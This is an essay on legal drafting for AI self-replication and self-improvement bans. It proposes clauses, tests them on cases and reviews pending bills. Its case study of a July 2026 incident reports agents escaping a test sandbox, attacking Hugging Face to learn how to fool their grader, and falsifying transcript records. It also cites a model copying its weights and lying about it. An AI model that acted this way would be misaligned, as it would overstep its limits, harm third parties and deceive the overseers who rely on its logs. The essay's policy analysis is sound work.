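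Banning the act avoids these problems and is the more common approach. In the rules they reviewed from outside the United States and China, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*) found that prohibitions address what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. They object that banning acts delays enforcement until harm has occurred. The objection is serious for autonomous replication because investigators may never find every copy. But a separate duty to prevent copying addresses it better than a capability ban that most of its targets already violate.

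### A first draft

The clause below is an illustration written for this reference:

1. A person who runs an AI system (the *operator*) commits an offence if the system sets up a running copy of itself on any computer.
2. A copy must be separate from the original and have the same functionality.
3. There is no offence if the owner of the computer or the operator of the system authorised the copy.
4. The operator must have intended the system to make the copy, or have seen a serious risk that it would and run the system anyway.
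5. The offence does not cover tests on computers with no outside connection.

The clause applies to operators because a court can punish them and they can usually stop the system. The operator is the company that runs the weights in the case of a chatbot, or whoever downloaded and ran the model if its weights are public. The clause doesn't cover a developer merely for publishing weights. If it did, the developer would be in the same position as the author of a popular password cracker under a "likely to be used" test.

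The definition of a copy comes from the Fudan experiments, and the test of authorisation comes from hacking law. The mental element includes recklessness because few operators will want a system to spread.

| Case | Result under the first draft | Is that right? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scaling in a data centre | No offence, because the company authorised the copies | Yes |
| A backup that nobody runs | No offence, because no copy is running | Yes on the company's disk, no on a stranger's |
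| An agent calls further instances of its own model | Depends on whether an instance is "separate" | Too unclear |
| A user tells a model to install itself on a server she rents | No offence, because she is the operator and authorised it | Yes |
| A modified or distilled descendant | No offence if it works differently from the original | No |
| Self-spreading malware that contains a small model | No offence, because the criminal authorised it | No |
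| An evaluation | No offence if the computers have no outside connection | Yes, but few tests would qualify |

### Where the draft fails

The worst mistake is in item 3, as the malware case shows. Anyone who deliberately sends a model to spread across strangers' computers is that model's operator and has authorised the copies, so under item 3 only reckless operators can be guilty. The clause has to require permission from both the operator and the person responsible for the computer.

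The clause should describe the second of these people as whoever is entitled to decide what runs on the machine, rather than as its "owner". A cloud company owns the server that the user rents and has probably never heard of her model, but the customer is normally entitled to decide what runs on a rented server. Courts already face a similar question about websites. Kerr (2026), in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, describes a dispute over whether Perplexity committed a federal hacking offence when Amazon's customers wanted its AI agent to help them shop and Amazon did not. In August an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. A replication statute should specify whose permission counts so that judges don't have to work it out.

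An operator's permission can also be too general. If a company permits its agents to copy themselves anywhere on its network, no human is directing any particular copy. The operator should have to name the computers and limit the number of copies. Automatic scaling would remain lawful, because engineers can set those limits in advance.

The backup case shows that the word "running" leaves a gap. Fortune (2026) describes an Apollo Research test in which Claude 3 Opus copied what it believed were its own weights to another server and then lied about it. Under the first draft, a real transfer like this would be lawful until somebody ran the copy. By then the weights could be anywhere, so the offence should cover the transfer itself.

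Calling further instances of a hosted model is different, because no weights leave the operator's control. OpenAI trains some of its models to launch *subagents*, further instances that take on part of a task. If the company shuts down the service, they all stop. The clause can exclude instances on the operator's own computers if the operator knows about them and can stop them, so the ban would still cover a hidden instance.

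Descendants are harder to define. IDAIS included new systems of "similar or greater abilities", but a court would then have to measure similarity, and the phrase could cover a system with no connection to the original. A better definition would use ancestry, counting a system as a descendant if it contains a substantial part of the original's weights, even in altered form, or if the original trained it to imitate itself. Investigators can compare two sets of weights, but training by imitation, known as distillation, would be harder to prove because the new model need not share any of the original's weights.

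"Substantial part" is somewhat vague, but this matters little because the clause applies only to unauthorized copies. An agent that installs an altered version of itself on a stranger's computer has done something wrong no matter how much of the original remains.

The ancestry test still misses an agent that installs somebody else's model as a substitute, as Claude presumably did in Palisade's experiment. A ban could cover every AI system the agent installs, but an AI office assistant would then be making an illegal copy if it added a speech-recognition program to a laptop without the IT department's permission. Hacking law already covers the break-in, so this gap is probably worth leaving.

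The exemption for tests is too narrow, since many tests need some network connection, for example to download software. It should depend on whether the copy stays on computers that the tester controls. Evaluators need the exemption only when they test whether a model will copy itself without approval, as the Fudan researchers did, because the ban doesn't cover copies they have approved.

### The revised clause

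This version is again an illustration written for this reference:

1. The operator of an AI system commits an offence if the system, or software that carries it, makes an unauthorised copy of the system. The operator must have intended an unauthorised copy, or have known of a serious risk of one and run the system anyway.
2. A *copy* is anything that contains all or a substantial part of the system's weights, altered or not, or a new AI system that the original trained to imitate it. It need not be running. An instance on the operator's own computers that the operator knows about and can stop is not a copy.
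3. A copy is *authorised* only if the operator and the person entitled to decide what runs on the computer both agreed to it beforehand. The operator must have named the computers and limited the number of copies.
4. A copy that a system makes during a test is not unauthorised while it stays on computers that the tester controls, provided that the tester notified the regulator beforehand and keeps full records.

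This version still allows automatic scaling, ordinary backups and subagents. The user with the rented server also stays within the law, as long as she names the server and her contract lets her install software. The criminal with the worm is guilty because the owners of the infected computers never agreed. The clause has no computing threshold because his model may be tiny.

The clause deliberately does not limit how many copies a company can authorise on its own computers, even copies of a dangerous model. Participants at a December 2025 meeting organised by The Future Society discussed a stricter rule that would deny advanced models direct access to the hardware that hosts them. This would make hidden copies harder to set up, but it would also stop companies from using agents to manage data centres. The participants noted that a capable model might get round the restriction by persuading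 a person to act for it.

### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them in a sandbox meant to isolate them from the internet, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

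The agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, then used passwords and other credentials that people had left exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production *workers* (processes that handle data for its users) and downloaded private data and four private code repositories. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they escaped to learn how to fool the program that would score them, not as an end in itself.

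The revised clause would probably not have applied. OpenAI's chronology of the intrusion covers stolen credentials, data and code, but no agent copying its own weights. Three details come close to replication:

- The agents installed a control program on Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attackers' control system as "self-migrating". But a program that relays commands doesn't contain a model.
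- One agent handed its notes and unfinished projects to another with the same task and a larger budget. The second agent carried on the work, but OpenAI had launched it separately.
- Hundreds of instances of one model worked together. Before the investigation, one of the investigators had thought that a single agent might have created several of the others. She found that they were "completely separate", as Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, explains.

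A law against replication would therefore not have covered the most serious known case of AI agents acting outside human control. The agents didn't need to copy themselves, because their developer had already launched tens of thousands of them. The Beijing statement has a separate red line for autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss. That red line fits the incident better, though whether it applied would depend on the size of the loss.

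Suppose the agents had also copied the research model's weights onto a Hugging Face server. The exemption wouldn't apply, because neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had agreed and the copy would have left the tester's computers. The case would then depend on whether OpenAI had known of a serious risk. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but OpenAI writes that the significance of this wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled a security incident in early July. A prosecutor would have to argue that what employees knew separately counts as the company's knowledge, and a statute should specify how far it does.

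Cotra is more worried about hidden copies inside the developer's own systems. She thinks leading agents will probably be able to establish one within six months of the investigation. The revised clause would treat such a copy as unauthorised, since nobody at the company had agreed to it. But the company would be the victim as well as the operator, and the threat of prosecution is unlikely to encourage it to look for the copy or admit to finding one.

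### When nobody intended the copy

People disagree about whether the agents were following instructions. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to dangerous actions "that no human directed". Woodward is right that the agents were pursuing a test score. But Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions allowed agents to exploit only one specified flaw in each task, and that agents realised the attack was out of bounds.

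A court applying existing law might have to choose between these descriptions. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that the same conduct would be a crime if a human had done it knowingly. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that the federal hacking statute requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. A Just Security article on generative AI explains that criminal law generally assumes a blameworthy human is behind a crime. An agent's written reasoning may show that the agent itself recognised a limit, but no court has yet decided how to judge intent when a program causes an intrusion.

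The question of how the law should treat unintended copies will come up again. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models also got into the production systems of three organisations during security tests. A legislature could impose strict liability for unintended copies, liability for negligence, or a duty to prevent and report them.

*Strict liability* would make the operator responsible for any unauthorised copy, whatever precautions it took. This has some appeal, because the operator chose to run the system and the owner of an infected computer can't easily find out what went wrong. Strict criminal liability, though, would punish careful operators along with careless ones and give a company that discovers a copy a strong reason to keep quiet. Strict liability suits compensation better. The operator would pay to remove the copy and repair the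 damage, and nobody would have to prove fault or go to prison.

Under a *negligence* rule, a court would ask whether a reasonably careful operator would have prevented the copy, which depends partly on whether the operator could have foreseen it. Independent Tribune suggests that foreseeability will become easier to prove if such incidents become more common. They already seem fairly common. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR, a research group that tests AI models, has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the possibility of a British offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real-world cyber harm.

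The weakness of a negligence standard is that nobody yet knows what reasonable care requires. If courts look to ordinary industry practice, a company could meet the standard by being as careless as the rest of its industry. Judges would also set the standard only after something had gone wrong, which works better for civil suits over damage than for criminal trials.

A *duty to prevent and report* specifies the precautions in advance. Operators of capable agents might have to isolate their tests, keep track of where their weights are, and be able to stop every instance. They would also have to report any incident to the regulator and anyone affected within a fixed time. A company that ignored these rules could face a penalty even if no copy ever appeared. Companies might follow the list and neglect dangers that aren't on it, but the regulator could update the list more easily than a criminal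 definition.

### Testing the duty on the July incident

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack, according to its technical report:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to the agents; on-call staff advise that stopping the test isn't necessary |
| 5 July | Staff find that someone has taken administrator-level control of the internal service |
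| 7 July | Security tests resume after repairs |
| 11 July | Agents begin to compromise Hugging Face's production systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |

A duty to report only copies would not have covered any of these events. Operators should instead have to report when a system gains access they had blocked. With a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the 5 July discovery by 8 July, three days before agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems. A regulator might not have read the report in time, and although OpenAI repaired the flaw it had found, its agents then found another. The law should therefore also forbid an operator to resume a test until it understands how the agents got out.

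Existing law often lacks such a trigger. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's law with the EU AI Act that found no duty to report near misses, and they found the same gap across the jurisdictions they studied. Agents constantly try small workarounds, so such a duty could overwhelm a regulator with reports. The law could require operators to log failed attempts and report only successful ones that gave an agent administrator rights, internet access, or access to someone else's computer.

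The operator also needs to keep its records where agents can't change them. OpenAI writes that the attempts it observed to falsify records of agents' actions didn't affect the logs its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, about 7% of the total. The falsifications they noticed were small, obvious tests, and they couldn't rule out subtler ones. In a prosecution under the replication clause, transcripts like these might be the main evidence of whether a copy existed and where it went.

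## Drafting a ban on AI self-improvement

A ban on replication can cover only copying done without permission, because nobody legitimately needs a model to install itself on a stranger's computer. That test doesn't work for self-improvement, which usually happens on the developer's own computers with the developer's approval. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, including code for training new models. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a programming agent built on its Gemini models, had sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, cutting the training time by 1%. A literal ban on "AI that improves AI" would forbid this, along with much of the laboratories' ordinary work.

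### Four meanings of self-improvement

Taken literally, self-improvement means that a system changes its own weights. A translation program does this if it keeps training on its users' corrections. Inspectors could detect such changes by comparing the weights before and after. But a ban on them would miss the main danger, because a model could design a far more capable successor without changing its own weights.

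"AI self-improvement" can also mean AI doing research on its successors, for example by choosing training data, writing code or running experiments. Laboratories already depend on AI for this work, often with an engineer checking the results.

A narrower meaning is research in which AI systems act on their results before a human has reviewed them. A company can observe and prevent this if the law defines what counts as a review.

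People most fear *recursive self-improvement*, a loop in which each generation of AI builds the next one faster. If the first generation takes 12 months to build and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as before, the next takes 8 months and the one after that 5.3 months. If nothing else got in the way, an endless series of generations would fit into 36 months. But if each generation also needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the two effects cancel out and every generation takes 12 months.

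Much of the dispute about whether AI progress will explode is over which of these two numbers is larger. A court can't settle that, and a prosecutor couldn't show that a loop had sped up until several generations had passed. A law meant to prevent the loop therefore has to forbid something earlier, and unreviewed research is the best candidate.

### What the proposals would do

In September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) relays CNBC's account of a summary that Khanna shared. The bill would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. It would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The agency would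 license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors would work inside every leading laboratory.

"Recursively improve" could cover all AI research that uses AI, or only a loop that speeds itself up. The rule about containment and shutdown controls is much easier to apply, because a company can list those controls and log every change to them. The criminal penalties that Stan describes also concern fairly concrete acts, as they apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and to people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system.

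Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan want to measure automated research before anyone restricts it. Their Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, introduced the month after the attack on Hugging Face, would not ban anything. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by his office, the bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, track how well AI systems can develop other AI models. CAISI could ask developers for their own figures, including estimates of the work they complete without human review and how they made those estimates. This power seems to apply to companies with government testing agreements, so a company might avoid it by not signing one.

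*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing their models. CAISI could also require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight". The paper concludes that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. That seems right, but to enforce a limit on capability growth, the agency would need a way to measure it. A new model may score 30% higher than its predecessor on one test and 3% higher on another, so the agency would have to decide which test counts. Inputs such as computing power are easier to measure.

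California legislators introduced several bills on AI self-improvement on 7 December 2026. State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers can devote to AI that builds more capable successors, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Developers would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others, and publish monthly reports that independent evaluators check. The state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter. *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), also in The San Francisco Focal, reports that the office could impose these limits only after certain regulatory findings.

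In *RTFB*, a close reading of two of the bills, Mowshowitz (2026) supports SB 27 because he expects it could seriously slow AI progress. He writes that a year earlier he would have been too worried about officials applying such a law badly or too aggressively to support it. Another bill, AB 1, would add self-improvement to the catastrophic risks covered by California's existing AI safety law. State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed the bluntest measure, a temporary pause on developing the technology, which KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) calls a moratorium.

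Campaigners and researchers have proposed stricter rules. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, asks governments to prohibit AIs from improving other AIs, as part of a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Read literally, this rule would now require the leading laboratories to stop using AI for most of their programming. It would prevent disputes about whether a human had reviewed the AI's work, but it would also forbid an engineer working on an AI system from accepting even one correction from a coding assistant.

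*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would restrict research that makes AI training more capable or efficient, whether people or machines do it. The treaty therefore doesn't need to define automation, and it also covers a human discovery that lets a small training run produce a dangerous model. However, it could also restrict a professor working alone at a whiteboard, which would raise the same free-speech problems as a ban on publishing research.

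| Proposal | What it bans | What it measures | What it licenses or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Control Over AI Act | Recursive self-improvement, and models that change their own controls, until an agency approves | Frontier models, through audits | Training and deployment |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Nothing | Unreviewed work and skill at autonomous research | Nothing |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Nothing automatically, but officials can block a release | Models, before internal or public use | Growth in capabilities, research inputs and human oversight |
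| California's SB 27 | Nothing outright | How developers divide their computing power | Computing for research, and how soon new models can do it |
| *A Narrow Path* | AIs that improve AIs | General ability and computing | Training of advanced models |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs and some research | Chips and training runs | Medium-sized training runs |

### What AI researchers think of a red line

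For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to an interview and spoke with the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Eleven participants worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

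The interviewees disagreed about whether to set red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Even supporters saw problems. The most important, raised by a forecasting researcher, was that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent.

Fifteen of the participants distinguished between carrying out experiments and having good ideas for them, and they often expected good ideas to be harder for AI. Suppose a law banned any model that scored above 80% on a test of reproducing published AI research. The threshold is precise, but the law would ban a model that passes because it programs well, even if it can't make an important discovery. It would also allow a model that has excellent ideas but scores 75% because it works carelessly.

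Vaguer wording can instead cover too much. One participant complained that self-improvement could include even "a compiler optimization", a routine technique for making programs run faster. Others expected compliance to be very hard to check, or feared that enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. They also worried about timing, and one said that a line drawn too early could hold back useful work, while one drawn too late would be useless.

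The sample doesn't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues found ten of the participants through recommendations and professional contacts, and people who worry about automated research were probably more willing to discuss it for an hour. One author developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. AI has also become much more capable since the interviews. But the argument about concrete lines drifting from the danger doesn't depend on how many people made it.

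This objection is strongest against rules based on test scores. A rule about conduct can target the danger more closely. For example, it could require a company to get a person's approval before a new model starts doing AI research. That requirement is concrete, and it directly addresses the loop of AI improving AI, as long as the approval is more than a formality.

### When approval becomes a formality

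Field and colleagues quote the Beijing statement as forbidding self-improvement "without explicit human approval", but the full phrase is "without explicit human approval and assistance". Under the shortened wording, a human's sign-off may be enough to permit self-improvement, even if no human helps carry it out.

Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 changes a day to a company's training software. One engineer working eight hours has about 29 seconds for each. She can click "approve" 1,000 times, or approve the whole day's changes in the morning before the agents propose any. Either way, a human has approved every change but probably understood very few of them. Competition makes this worse. A professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected that once people become the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

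Legally required approvals have become empty formalities before. In 2010 the American public learned that a GMAC Mortgage employee had been signing about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, swearing that he personally knew the facts in them. He had about a minute for each, so the requirement of a sworn human signature protected almost nobody.

European data protection law restricts important decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing". A company could try to avoid this rule by having a clerk confirm every automated decision. In 2018 guidance, European regulators rejected such token reviews and required a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily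 on the score. An AI law could similarly disregard a reviewer who only repeats a machine's recommendation.

A statute can make approval more substantial by requiring a named reviewer, so that an investigator knows whom to question. The reviewer shouldn't be criminally liable for an honest mistake, because careful people would refuse the job if they were.

The reviewer also needs enough time. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, one person can do 16 in an eight-hour day, not 1,000. The law should therefore require approval only for a few large decisions, such as starting a research project, beginning a big training run, or handing the research over to a new model. If it required approval for every line of code, reviewers would almost certainly approve code without reading it.

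Without records, the reviewer may see only the AI's summary of its own work. Agents falsified entries in their transcripts in the July 2026 incident, so a reviewer should have access to original logs that the agents can't alter. A log should also show which documents the reviewer opened and for how long, although a company could game this by leaving documents open on a screen.

Finally, the reviewer needs the power to refuse approval, which should stop the work until a senior executive overrules her in writing. The company shouldn't be able to dismiss her for refusing or tie her pay to the speed of the research. If a reviewer refuses nothing for a year, her colleagues may have proposed only acceptable work, but an inspector would have reason to look closer.

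None of these conditions directly tests whether the reviewer is paying attention. Airports test their security staff by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray scans they watch. A regulator could similarly plant faulty proposals among the real ones. A reviewer who catches only 3 of 20 planted proposals is not providing much oversight, however long she spends on each.

### Measuring automated research

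A regulator can't inspect every approval, so it needs figures that show how far a company has automated its research. The Whitesides bill includes one such figure, the share of work that no human reviewed. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers on a related question, how much of their work they could fully delegate to Claude. More than half said at most 20%. That figure is probably far too low now.

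The unreviewed share depends heavily on what the company counts. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes to a training system in a month. People review 950 small corrections but not the 50 changes that redesign the training method. The company can report that only 5% of the work was unreviewed. If it splits each small correction into two, the figure falls to 2.6%. But if the 50 redesigns used 80% of the computing power, the unreviewed share is 80% when measured by computing power. That measure is more useful because it is harder to pad with trivial work, though an experiment that uses little computing power can still lead to an important discovery.

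Another measure is how much AI speeds up research. In an experiment in early 2025, METR let 16 experienced programmers use AI tools on some tasks, chosen at random, and not on others. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved a lot since then, so the 19% is out of date, but the experiment is a good reason not to rely on staff impressions. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that 16 employees' estimates of how much Claude Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

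A company could also choose whether to report the speed-up for coding or for research as a whole, and both figures would be accurate. If coding takes 50 of every 100 hours of research and AI makes it ten times as fast, the same research takes 55 hours, which is only about 1.8 times as fast. One participant told Field and colleagues that a tenfold gain for AI researchers would be an important milestone, and a law using that figure would have to specify which work to time. Measuring a speed-up also requires some people to keep working without AI for comparison, which companies may no longer be willing to arrange.

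SB 27 focuses on computing power, which outsiders can check against equipment and electricity records. But a cap on the *share* of computing only weakly limits the amount. Under a 20% cap, a company with 100,000 chips may use 20,000 for this research. If it buys another 100,000 to serve customers, it may use 40,000. The cap would favour companies with large consumer businesses over small research laboratories. A company could also count its own researchers' use of a commercial coding agent as serving customers. Mowshowitz reports that one commentator who likes other parts of the bill worries about this kind of cap.

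The waiting period before a new model does research is easier to check, because it depends on two dates. A company could still begin the waiting period with an unfinished version and keep training it during that time. The law would have to restart the wait after a substantial change, but small updates are so common that restarting it after every one would amount to a permanent ban.

Tests of a model's skill at AI research can give earlier warning than any of these figures, because they measure what the model could do if its developer let it. Figures on computing and review measure what the developer permits, so a regulator would learn most by comparing them with the test results. For example, if a company has a model that can run research projects alone but reports no increase in unreviewed work, an inspector should find out why.

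### An illustrative clause

These measures are too easy to game to define a crime, but they could help an inspector decide whether a company is obeying a rule about conduct. One such rule might read:

1. A developer of a model above the computing threshold commits an offence if it knowingly lets an AI system do *automated AI research* without a valid approval.
2. An AI system does automated AI research if it chooses a change meant for such a model, tests the change by training a model of any size, and uses the result to choose another change.
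3. Searching automatically through settings that a person listed in advance is not automated AI research.
4. An approval must describe the project and limit its computing power and duration. A model that the project produces may not do automated AI research without a new approval.
5. An approval is valid only if a named employee gave it after checking the original records, with enough time to do so and the power to refuse.

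The clause covers only a cycle of choosing, testing and choosing again, so an engineer can still ask an AI to write code or run a single experiment. Item 2 includes small test models because researchers usually try ideas on them before spending money on a large one. Item 4 is the most important because it puts a person between each generation and the next, where a loop would otherwise speed up.

| Case | Who chooses the change? | Result |
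|---|---|---|
| Automated parameter search | A program, from settings a person listed | No offence |
| Training on AI-written data | Usually people | No offence, unless an agent runs the whole cycle without approval |
| Distillation | Usually people | No offence |
| Compiler optimisation | A compiler, following fixed rules | No offence |
| An agent fixes its own tools | The agent, but it doesn't change a model | No offence |
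| An unattended research run | The agents | Offence without a valid approval |

In an *automated parameter search*, a program trains many versions of a model with different settings, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step, and keeps the best. Companies have done this for years, and item 3 is meant to protect it, but the item is too broad. A professor told Field and colleagues that automating AI research might be "essentially a humongous search" through such choices. A company could have a person list "any training program under 10,000 lines" as the available settings, and its agents could then invent new methods without approval. Item 3 should cover only searches that leave the training program's code unchanged.

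Training on AI-written data is now routine. For example, a model might write a million mathematics problems with answers, and engineers might use them to train its successor. The clause doesn't apply here because the engineers decide what to change. It would apply, even with the same kind of data, if an agent made those decisions by noticing that the successor was weak at geometry, writing new problems, retraining it and then looking for the next weakness.

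The clause also allows distillation when people plan it. A distilled model is usually no more capable than the one it learned from, so distillation may not look like self-improvement. But the distilled model is cheaper to run, and a company might use the savings to run ten times as many AI research agents, which the clause doesn't limit. A limit on computing power for automated research, like the one in SB 27, would address this better.

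A compiler translates a program into instructions for a chip and rearranges them to run faster. An ordinary compiler follows rules that people wrote and doesn't use test results to plan new research. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini is a harder case. The system proposed many versions of a calculation, tested them and built on the best, which resembles the forbidden cycle. It tested them by measuring their speed, not by training models, so item 2 probably doesn't apply. That seems acceptable for a 1% saving. But if an agent doubled the speed of training, the effect could be as large as doubling the company's chips. The developer should have to report such large gains, even if they remain legal.

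Agents often fix their own tools. If an agent's web browser keeps crashing, the agent may rewrite the script that controls it, and requiring approval for such fixes would make agents much less useful. The rule should be stricter if the tool is the software that records the agent's actions or limits its access. Khanna's separate ban on models that change their own containment or shutdown controls would cover some of these cases, and a drafter should add a similar provision.

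Suppose a company's agents work on a better training method over a weekend. On Friday a reviewer approves a project that has a fixed computing budget and ends on Monday morning. The agents run 400 small experiments, which is legal even though nobody is watching. On Saturday they produce a model that is better at research than they are. Under item 4, the new model can't take over the research until a reviewer has examined it, so the company loses up to two days. Without item 4, the agents could go through several generations of models before anybody returned to the office.

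If the agents hand over the research anyway, the company hasn't *knowingly* let them, so it commits no offence. As with unintended copies, the law would need a separate duty to prevent and report such incidents. A company could also avoid the clause by dividing the cycle between two subsidiaries, so the law should treat companies under common control as one developer.

### A ban, a licence or a reporting duty

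The clause lets a company's own employee approve automated research. A stricter law could forbid the research or require a government licence for it, and a milder one could require only reports.

The best argument for a complete ban is that rapid self-improvement may leave no time to correct a mistake. A company that stops alone would fall behind its competitors, even if all of them would prefer to go slower, and a ban gives each company some assurance that the others have stopped too. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. But a national ban doesn't bind foreign laboratories, and it would stop automated research on making AI safer, which often uses the same methods.

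A licence could allow that safety research and impose conditions on the rest. The regulator could approve a small project, see what happened, and then permit a larger one. Some researchers Field and colleagues interviewed wanted rules that could adapt in this way, and one thought that automated AI research might arrive and turn out to be "not that big of a deal". But the licence must apply before a company uses a model internally. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected models that can do AI research to stay inside the companies that build them, and only a fifth expected public release. Hashim and colleagues describe a Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, that would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but a company could run a self-improvement loop for months without releasing anything.

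A reporting duty does the least damage if legislators have misjudged the danger. It also produces the information they need to set sensible limits, since nobody outside the companies knows how much AI research is already automated. Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, and one wanted "mandatory reporting and monitoring" instead of red lines. But reports don't stop anything, and a monthly report gives little warning if a new generation takes only a few weeks. Companies may also leave out embarrassing facts unless outsiders check. The San Francisco Focal reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging among other things that it had failed to disclose in time that it had lost control of experimental models.

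It makes sense to require reports immediately and add limits as regulators learn which measures work. The rule against handing research to an unapproved model could also start immediately, because it doesn't depend on any of those measures and a company can obey it without waiting for a new agency. Mowshowitz thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, while Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take 18 months to start. If he is right, recursive self-improvement could happen before a licensing system that began work in mid-2028 was in place.
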